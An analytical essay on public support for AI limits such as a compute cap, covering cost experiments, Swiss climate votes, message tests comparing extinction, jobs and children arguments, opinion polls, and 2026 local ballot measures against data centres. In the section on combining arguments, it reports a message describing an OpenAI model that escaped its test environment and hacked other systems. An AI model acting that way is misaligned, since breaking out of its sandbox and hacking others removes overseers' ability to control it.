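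In an experiment on sharing COVID-19 vaccines with other countries, Nair and Peyton (2022, *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*) found that Americans were 18 points less likely to choose an agreement costing $20 per household than one costing $1. A price of $5 reduced support by 7 points. In the climate experiment, going from 0.5% to 1% of GDP added over $600 a year to an American household's costs but reduced support by only 10 points. Per dollar, the vaccine price had about sixty times the effect. The experiments show that people prefer to pay less, but we cannot use them to predict how many supporters a given bill would lose.

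### Swiss voters and a petrol surcharge

A policy can lose a real vote when opponents campaign on its price. In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a revised CO2 Act that the government, parliament and most of the large parties supported. The act would have allowed a surcharge of up to 12 centimes on a litre of petrol and added between 30 and 120 francs to the price of a plane ticket. The government estimated the extra cost to an average family of four at about 100 francs a year.

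Opponents called the law expensive, useless and unfair. Those complaints are close to what *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) found in a survey of more than 40,000 people in twenty countries. Support for climate policies depended on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, and on how they thought it would affect poorer households and their own.

Two years later, 59.1% of Swiss voters approved a different climate law, which set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and contained no new taxes. It set aside 3.2 billion francs for new heating systems and cleaner technology, so taxpayers would still pay, but drivers would not see the cost at the petrol station. Other factors besides the visible charges probably contributed to the different result. Two proposals to restrict pesticides had brought many rural voters to the polls in 2021, and Russia's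 invasion of Ukraine had since made relying on imported gas look unwise.

A visible cost can also lead people to protest. About 280,000 people joined the first day of France's "yellow vest" protests in November 2018, which began over a planned increase in fuel tax. The government dropped the increase within three weeks. Protests for limits on AI have been far smaller everywhere, and a similar revolt is probably a greater risk to a cap than low turnout among its supporters.

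### How far climate policy resembles a compute cap

Under both a compute cap and a climate agreement, people accept a cost now to reduce a shared risk. Both also work better if other countries join, so the public's preference for wide participation in climate agreements probably carries over to AI. Fathom's result on American control does not contradict this. In the climate experiment, people preferred an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves, but checking whether a country keeps its promises takes away less control than deciding how fast it may develop AI.

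The comparison with energy is weaker on cost. Nearly everyone buys energy, and drivers see fuel prices posted at filling stations, but many people use AI for free or hardly at all. YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. A cap on research compute would mainly delay better models, and that cost would not appear on anyone's bill.

Many people also do not expect to lose anything if AI slows down. In the same poll, most Americans thought AI would reduce jobs, and more expected it to harm the economy than to help it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. Change Research surveyed 1,741 voters in February 2026, and 70% expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43% expected mostly negative changes and 25% mostly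 positive ones, with job losses the most common fear, according to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*.

Supporters of a compute cap could tell office workers that it would protect their jobs, at least for a while, whereas climate campaigners have to persuade coal miners and car workers that their jobs are worth risking. The cap might reduce economic growth, but voters who associate that growth with layoffs may count this in its favour. This advantage would shrink if opponents could point to a specific cost to households, because people who distrust AI can still object to paying more for it.

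### A $30 billion cap and two ways to pay for it

The following figures are an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of what a compute cap would cost. Suppose that one reduced American output by 0.1% in an economy of $30 trillion, and that the loss fell evenly on about 130 million households:

0.001 × $30 trillion = $30 billion a year

$30 billion ÷ 130 million = about $230 per household a year

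That comes to about $19 a month, which is within the range where most people in the data-centre poll stopped accepting higher bills. The cap would lose about three points of support if Americans reacted as they did to climate costs in 2012, but it could lose eighteen or more if they reacted as they did to the cost of sharing vaccines. Supporters could make the loss sound much less alarming than $230 by saying that an economy growing at 2% a year would reach any given size about eighteen days later.

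If five AI companies bore the $30 billion equally instead of households, the policy would move from majoritarian to entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's typology. It would almost certainly poll better. It would also face stronger opponents, because a company facing a $6 billion loss could spend $60 million, only 1% of that loss, on lobbying and advertising.

The two versions would soon overlap, because if the companies recovered half of their losses through higher prices, households would pay an average of $115, and heavy users and their employers would pay more. The companies would also have a strong incentive to advertise the household figure, much as the California Chamber of Commerce warned voters about job losses from SB 1047.

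A much larger cost might still be worth paying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 per person. Jones calculates that, if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. That is $1.5 trillion a year, or more than $11,000 per household, fifty times the cost in the illustration. Even if spending that much would be reasonable under these assumptions, voters might not agree to pay, since some of the Americans who turned down a $20 vaccine agreement had just lived through a pandemic.

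### Whether voters expect companies to pay

There is a strong case from this evidence that polls exaggerate support for AI limits. Pollsters have mostly named costs that are vague, uncertain or borne by someone else. When researchers attached even small sums to climate agreements and vaccine sharing, support fell, and in Switzerland a surcharge of a few centimes helped to defeat a law that nearly the whole political establishment wanted. The 80% who accept slower AI development have agreed to give up faster progress, which they cannot picture and may not want anyway. No well-funded campaign has yet told them what slower development would cost their families.

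The reply is that voters leave out household costs because they expect the companies to pay, and with a compute cap they may be largely right. SB 27 would bind perhaps five developers, none of which could charge customers separately for complying. Competition from companies outside the cap would also make it harder for them to raise prices. On this view, telling every poll respondent to expect a $230 bill would mislead them as badly as mentioning no cost.

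This reply is fairly convincing for a cap on research, at least in its first years, but less so for a deployment limit that takes away a tool people use at work. But Navigator Research found more support for making technology companies pay than for slowing them down. It tested two answers to the argument that America should encourage more data centres for the sake of jobs and competition with China. An answer that called for continued building, while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share, scored a net +44. An answer that called for slowing or stopping construction scored only +4, even though it also blamed data centres for raising consumers' costs and enriching billionaires. A compute cap would slow the companies down without necessarily making them pay anybody, so its supporters cannot count on the popularity of the first answer.

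## Which arguments about AI risk move people

Support for AI limits can fall when people hear about the limits' drawbacks. A good argument might win back some supporters, or persuade people who already support limits to act on that support. Campaigners disagree about which argument would do this. Some tell the public plainly that advanced AI could kill everyone, while others would start with jobs, children and the power of technology companies.

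Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for starting with everyday harms. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, a European think tank and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI. They think AI could cause human extinction and want governments to prevent it, but they doubt that extinction messages get many people to act.

### Eighteen messages about six kinds of harm

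In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each respondent saw four messages chosen at random, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes people choose between messages, whereas people in Fathom's survey could rate everything as important.

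Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, and their scores were closer together than those for any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People tended to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

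Wording mattered too. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can greatly lower a theme's result, and better-written messages about extinction might have done better.

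Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so the ranking is fairly secure for these messages. The size of the differences is harder to interpret, because a MaxDiff score measures how often people preferred a message to the others on the screen. Suppose a jobs message would get three people in a hundred to sign a petition and an extinction message would get two. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would score much higher, just as it would if it could get thirty to sign. Respondents also could not say that none of the four messages would make them act.

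The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt that even jobs, the winning theme, would move people to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They might therefore prefer the jobs message but respond to it by retraining rather than contacting a senator.

### The two groups judged easiest to mobilise

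The five-country survey of June 2025 helps explain why the researchers want to attach AI to other subjects. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about AI directly, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. AI could therefore gain attention as part of the debates about unemployment and mental health, even if few people ranked it high by itself.

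The researchers also asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and used the answers to sort them into twenty groups. They judged two of these groups to be the easiest to mobilise:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, are educated, heavy users of AI who join protests much more often than average. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
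- "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions at high rates, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

Together these groups make up roughly one adult in nine in the five countries, which would be a very large issue public in Converse's sense if they cared enough. But the researchers chose them partly because their members already vote, protest or sign petitions. That makes them sensible people for a campaign to approach, but doesn't show they would act on AI. World Guardians, for instance, worry more than average about climate change and may already spend their spare time on it.

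### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are hard to get across for two of the same reasons as compute limits: people understand exponential growth poorly and feel no personal connection to the issue. People also avoid thinking about death, they add, so campaigners must start with harms people can picture. They argue that once these harms have made AI a more important issue, politicians will come under pressure to pass rules, some of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

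The claim about death fits the researchers' own results poorly. People in their focus groups kept mentioning Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and children were one of the strongest themes. Weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than inequality. The claim rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. In "Many Labs 4" (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories had failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known findings. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the effect in messages about AI.

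Disbelief may be a better explanation. The *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, included five focus groups in April 2026. Two participants sounded unconvinced rather than frightened. One said people could simply pull the plug on a dangerous AI, and the other compared the warnings to the scare about computers failing in the year 2000.

The same study played five recorded messages to a national sample in late 2025. The 2,774 adults in the weighted sample used a slider to rate how persuasive each message was, from 0 to 100, as they listened. A message about keeping AI under human control in the long term finished lowest, at 66.1, while one proposing an independent regulator finished at 72.2. When people rated the messages again afterwards, the long-term message gained considerably with most groups, and a message about innovation and growth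 came last. If people had resisted the long-term message because they found it unbearable to think about, more time to think would probably not have raised its rating so much.

Poor understanding of exponential growth could explain why predictions of very fast AI progress seem unreal. But giving people a date does not seem to change much. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. People given earlier dates worried slightly more about their jobs, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly. This result also casts some doubt on the idea that warnings about jobs will mobilise people.

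There is more evidence that people need a personal connection to a risk. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people felt closer to distant policy risks after using AI to create scenarios about their own lives. But the experiments also suggest that campaigners could make a distant risk feel personal instead of campaigning on a different one. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to memories of real wartime destruction.

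The connection can be to someone else's life, though. In the American message test, people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them had retired and their children had grown up. The *UK Compass* found that parents of children under 18 were slightly less concerned about AI's threat to children than other adults. People may mainly need to be able to picture the harm happening to somebody.

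Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no mass movement. Part of the reason may be that campaigners were not addressing the public, so some people never heard the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors had spent the previous decade funding groups that tried to persuade elite institutions. When ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, turned to the public, the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

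### Two in three see a risk of extinction

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that public concern about existential risk was growing. That has changed, at least on the American left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues still described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised advanced democracies. If concern about extinction becomes a liberal cause, it may gain activists but lose some of the Republicans who now support strict rules.

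A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by Public First from 13 to 15 September 2026, found widespread concern in both parties (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, which the article rounds to two thirds. The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Donald Trump.

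If the 17% meant their answer literally, they believe there is a nearly certain danger of human extinction, but few people behave as if they believe that. Some probably chose the answer to express strong disapproval of AI. The poll also followed a summer of security incidents and public calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings were sincere, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

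Still, the poll is good evidence that most people are willing to consider extinction, though it is less clear what they want done about it. Some 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. At least 15% of the sample must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk without choosing the pause.

An earlier poll gives a better idea of how little this belief affects people's priorities. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both.

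2 ÷ 27 = about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue

4 ÷ 73 = about 5% of everyone else did

These figures are approximate because of rounding, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. This is good evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' practical point, even if their explanation is wrong. The poll came before most of the summer's incidents, so both numbers may have risen since.

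People can also believe in the danger without fearing it most. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. The two sorts of argument drew about equal support for government action in the October AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, the Associated Press reports.

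### Experiments that compare the arguments

Random assignment can help show whether an argument changes people's minds or merely appeals to those who already agree. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on a randomised experiment from March 2026 in which the British group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and people had time to read about the harm, which makes this a fairer test than a choice between short slogans. The result is close to that of the American message test.

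Earlier experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that extinction warnings do at least change opinions. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, those who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The results count against some critics' argument that such warnings distract people from problems AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found little support for that argument in the wider public debate. Campaigners can therefore raise extinction without making people care less about jobs or children, though they may still compete with other groups for funding and officials' time.

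A single evening event about AI risk can change people's minds quite a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views most. However, the audience had chosen to attend and began with a median estimate of 50%, so it was not much like the general public, and the survey did not compare it with people who did not attend.

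All of these studies measured concern or stated willingness, which people can express without acting. A better test would show people different arguments at random, offer everyone the same real petition for a compute cap, and count the signatures. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of early December 2026. The best evidence so far is that extinction is a weaker opening argument than jobs or children, but it is unknown how many more people would act because of a better opening.

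### The billionaire argument in Britain

Naming someone to blame is another way to make AI policy more concrete. The *UK Compass* asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and encouraging business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% chose to support business. The answers by voting intention were:

| Party | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
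|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

The report calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between supporters of the left-wing Greens and those of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Majorities of both groups chose it, although their shares differed by 35 points. But neither option, as quoted, mentioned AI. The answers show that many British voters of different parties distrust billionaires, and the researchers' inference from this to AI regulation is a reasonable guess. Their claim that no other frame worked is also hard to reconcile with their finding that 85% of the public wanted stronger laws on AI.

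The recorded messages give more direct evidence that naming a culprit moves people. The most popular one accused American technology firms of using British creators' work without paying, and approval rose by nearly 12 points in eight seconds around the word "robbery". It scored 75.4 on reflection. The message named a victim and a remedy as well as a culprit, but it was about copyright, which has little to do with how much compute a developer uses.

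The *UK Compass* also argues that supporters of regulation are more politically active than opponents. In the group it calls "Alarmed Populists", 57% had signed a petition in the previous year and roughly a quarter had contacted their MP. Among "Market Optimists", the group most favourable to innovation, 45% had done nothing political. These actions could concern any subject, not just AI, so the figures describe people who know how to take political action, much like the two groups in the five-country survey.

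### From jobs and children to compute caps

Arguments about AI risk can mobilise people for policies that don't cap the compute used in training runs. Parents who worry about chatbots can ask for age limits, safer products or a ban in schools, as parents in New York and Los Angeles did. People who worry about their jobs can ask for retraining, better unemployment pay or a say in how their employer uses AI. Anger at billionaires could lead to higher taxes or stricter competition law.

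Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns about AI to lead to broader rules. They compare AI to the environment, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually joined into one political cause. They hope for safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. Governments could use these rules against catastrophic risks too, and an agency that already employs auditors could more easily enforce stricter rules later. But none of the four is a compute cap, so even if the strategy worked as planned, it would produce something closer to SB 1047 than to SB 27.

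They also admit that a campaign could stall at symbolic measures such as age restrictions. The *UK Compass* raises the same concern about campaigns on children's safety, because AI companies could accept age checks and content filters without changing much else. A campaign about jobs is more likely to lead to a cap, since slower progress would give workers more time. But limits on how employers deploy existing models could give workers much of the same protection and would be easier to explain.

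People's views of existing rules may matter as well as how much they fear AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements was strongly related to political alignment and to whether people considered the planned EU rules adequate. The data cannot show whether people's views of the EU rules shaped their support or the reverse, but they suggest that a European campaign would have to explain why the AI Act is not enough.

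Campaigners may be able to combine several arguments. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated them as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most compelling case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The real incident gives listeners a reason to believe the warnings about catastrophe, which the British focus groups did not have. The groups were small, and a story that persuades people in a two-hour session may not persuade them as a headline.

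Senator Bernie Sanders combined much the same arguments in a speech on 1 December 2026. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he spoke about jobs, privacy, children's emotional well-being and the political spending of "Big Tech oligarchs". But he based his call for a ban on superintelligence mainly on experts' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity.

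## The 2026 local votes on data centres

The 2026 local votes on data centres in the United States are the clearest case so far of ordinary citizens acting on something connected with AI. AI runs in data centres, which are warehouses of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. The largest can draw as much electricity as a city. By 13 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year and limited development in 46 of them. The count comes from *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks elections.

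### What was on the ballots

Voters decided 41 of the 47 measures on 3 November, midterm election day. Bonatesta (2026) breaks them down in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine 3 | Approved |
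| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio 2 | Approved |
| Voters must approve large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| Developers must give financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Illinois 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote for data centres | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Opening land to data centres | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
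| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Stricter review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota 1 | Defeated |

Opponents of data centres got what they wanted in every case in the table except the last. Some of the partial bans have only narrow exceptions, while others stop only large sites. Many bans and moratoriums set the threshold at 25 megawatts of peak demand (Montminy 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). That is roughly what 20,000 American homes use on average, so a town with such a rule can still have an ordinary server building.

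Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three, with one each in six other states. Four of the Ohio votes concerned parcels of land for the same $6 billion project in Wilmington, so there were fewer separate disputes than votes. Nine of the 41 were advisory.

Of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia knew about in September, 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions, and local governing bodies had referred the other seven to voters (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). People therefore voted mostly where neighbours had already organised, and where residents welcomed a data centre, they had no reason to hold a vote.

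Even so, polls suggest that opponents would have won in most places. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. Power 107's *Port Washington passes bill to give public say* reports that 69% of Wisconsin voters said in a Marquette poll that the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Two Wisconsin cities then voted for limits, with 66% and 63% in favour. Here the polls were a fair guide to how people would vote, but nobody has yet been able to check this for a compute cap.

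### The towns that voted the other way

The North Dakota exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a change to the city charter by 325 to 105. The change would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project.

Harwood's rejection of the charter change is weak evidence that the town likes data centres, despite the headline of Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. According to the article, the change would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor said the measure also covered other businesses and would have been a financial burden on so small a city. Supporters of the measure explained the result differently. They complained that a rewritten ballot summary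 made it sound more burdensome, and the regional chamber of commerce had joined some residents in paying for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, went against the trend more clearly on 1 December, when they approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The limit is more than eight times the project's announced cost. Residents had forced the two votes, one on $50 billion and one on $5 billion, by collecting 425 signatures for each. But the votes were on the financing, not on whether the data centre should be built, and construction had begun months earlier, according to KUAR's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026).

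Including Clarksville, voters had limited development in 46 of 49 measures. Two more votes were due in December: Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on sites of 25 megawatts or more.

In Harwood and Clarksville, a project was already under way and the vote could not directly stop it, so some people may have seen little point in voting against it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Port Washington, Wisconsin, was in the same position and two thirds of its voters chose the limit.

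### Port Washington, from proposal to vote

Port Washington is a city of roughly 12,000 people on Lake Michigan. Vantage Data Centers bought more than 1,900 acres there for a campus that Oracle and OpenAI would use. The plan relied on a tax incremental financing district, in which a city pays for the roads, pipes and other works a development needs and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. Ziehm reports in *Data center foes try to force referendum* that the district would cover $459 million of project costs.

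Opponents formed Great Lakes Neighbors United and collected signatures for an ordinance that would require a public vote on large districts of this kind. They had almost reached their goal of 1,000 signatures when the city council unanimously approved the district. The group still submitted its petition, though Ziehm reports in *Data center foes to submit petition but is it too late?* that the mayor considered the project settled.

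The mayor was right about that project, because the ordinance would apply only to future districts worth $10 million or more. But once the petition had enough signatures, the council had to pass the ordinance or put it on the ballot. Business groups sued the city to stop the vote. City officials said they largely agreed with the groups but had no choice, and a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that its result might not stand, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

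The same activists also tried to remove the mayor, Ted Neitzke. They gathered about 1,200 signatures in 60 days but needed 1,591 to force a recall election, Ziehm reports in *Data center-driven recall effort falls short*. About 1,200 would have been enough for the ballot measure. Whether a vote was held depended on a few hundred people's willingness to sign and on how many signatures the law required for each type of vote.

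On 7 April the ordinance passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). Turnout was 50.88% of registered voters, so about a third of everyone registered in the city voted yes. The same ballot included a state Supreme Court race, so the turnout cannot all be attributed to the referendum. Neither side's campaign spending appears to have been published. According to Katzenberger's *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (2026), the referendum seems to have been the first of its kind in any American municipality.

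People in Port Washington mobilised for an ordinance that did not affect the campus they disliked. A founder of the group said residents deserved "a seat at the table when their tax dollars are on the line". What Wilson calls client politics usually relies on costs being spread too thinly for people to notice, but $459 million is about $38,000 for every resident of Port Washington. That is large enough to notice, although it overstates what residents stood to lose, since the developer's taxes were supposed to repay the money.

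### Why neighbours acted

People could picture what they were voting on because a data centre, unlike a compute threshold, has a physical location. In Trenton, Ohio, a company was building a 250-megawatt data centre on former farmland. A man living half a mile away told reporters that he wanted a ban "because of its location", according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026).

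The harms they feared were local too. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* lists electricity prices, water use, noise and air pollution among the motives behind petition drives in several cities. In Monterey Park, California, an organiser said one proposed building would have tripled local electricity use (Hayes 2026, *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers*). Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends largely on how regulators divide the cost of new power lines and generators. But only 14% of Americans told Annenberg they expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, so the industry had little public trust on the subject from the start.

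Some opponents already had a movement to build on. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to Black environmental organisers' years-long fight over utility costs and pollution.

People also objected to secrecy and to being shut out of decisions. In *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. One of the measure's supporters said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. The company said it held town halls and forums well beyond what the law required. In Janesville, Wisconsin, campaigners complained that the city had been slow to respond to their concerns. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation told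 Schulz (2026) that anger at "being shut out" had helped the November measures pass (*Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

Finally, residents had a ballot, which gave them a deadline, a yes-or-no question and a good chance of changing the outcome. In the Wisconsin village of Wrightstown, 87% voted against data centres in August, and many said the question was their main reason for voting in that day's primary, according to NBC26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*. This is strong evidence that the issue mobilised people, especially as the vote was only advisory. In Festus, Missouri, where the council had approved a $6 billion data centre, voters in an ordinary election removed all four council members seeking another term, according to E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*.

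The small numbers involved also helped local campaigns. Olson's obstacle, that each person can leave the work to others, is much lower when a few hundred signatures are enough and the organisers know many of the signers. Ohio's towns held more of these votes than those of any other state, but a campaign there for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed. It needed 413,487 signatures, or more than 4,000 a day between 26 March, when the attorney general cleared it to begin, and the 1 July deadline.

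The score of 46 out of 47 leaves out every campaign that officials or judges stopped. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes two such cases. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, threw out about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a data centre's tax incentives could not go to a referendum. In Trenton, the council rejected a petition in August after an argument over who counted as an "elector", and so how many signatures made up 10% of electors, according to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026). Supporters planned to go to the Ohio Supreme Court, and they evidently got their vote in the end, because Montminy lists Trenton among the places with a measure.

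### Were these votes on AI?

The results varied with what the question mentioned. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) gives the figures for Joliet and Chouteau Township, both in Illinois. The Monterey Park figure comes from Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

| Place | What the question was about | Share against data centres or for a limit |
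|---|---|---|
| Harwood | Large industrial projects | 24% |
| Janesville | Large projects on one site | 63% |
| Port Washington | Large tax districts | 66% |
| Joliet | Data centres to power AI | Nearly 80% |
| Chouteau Township | Data centres | 83% |
| Wrightstown | Data centres | 87% |
| Monterey Park | Data centres | 88% |

Questions about data centres got larger majorities than questions about development in general. Business groups had argued that the general rules could also delay housing and factories, which probably lost those measures some votes. Joliet's question named artificial intelligence, but its majority was no larger than those in places where the question did not. These are only a few towns, and they differ in many other ways, but if hostility to AI had been driving the votes, naming it would probably have made a visible difference.

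The reasons on the ballot also concerned things other than AI. The stated aims of Monterey Park's measure were to protect air, drinking water and public health, and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voters' approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, whatever their purpose.

People opposed data centres before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town, approved a huge data centre for Meta. In March 2022 a local party that opposed it won the most seats on the council, and Meta dropped the plan that summer.

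The best evidence on the other side comes from AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, which uses the institute's June 2026 survey. It offered respondents three pairs of options:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a data centre out, or allow one with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
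| Keep a data centre out, or allow one with AI safety guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| A data centre with guardrails, or one with no rules | 74% | 6% | 20% |

Opposition to the data centre fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the proposal included AI safety rules. Those rules would not make the building quieter or reduce its water use, so some of the people who changed their answer must have been worried about AI, or have taken the rules as a sign that the operator was responsible in general. The survey cannot separate these two reasons. A useful comparison would have been a data centre with guaranteed limits on noise and electricity bills. If that had also reduced opposition by 19 points, respondents might simply be more willing to accept any building that comes with conditions.

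The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a local data centre with guardrails. But only 47% of all voters chose that data centre over having none, so such large majorities in both parties must come from the last pair, where both options were data centres. The party figures therefore don't measure how many people are willing to have one nearby.

People who live near a proposed data centre may also be harder to satisfy than survey respondents. Kertscher (2026) reports in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* that the Wisconsin village turned down the project even though the developer offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any developer had before. This was one village, and the developer offered local benefits rather than rules for AI.

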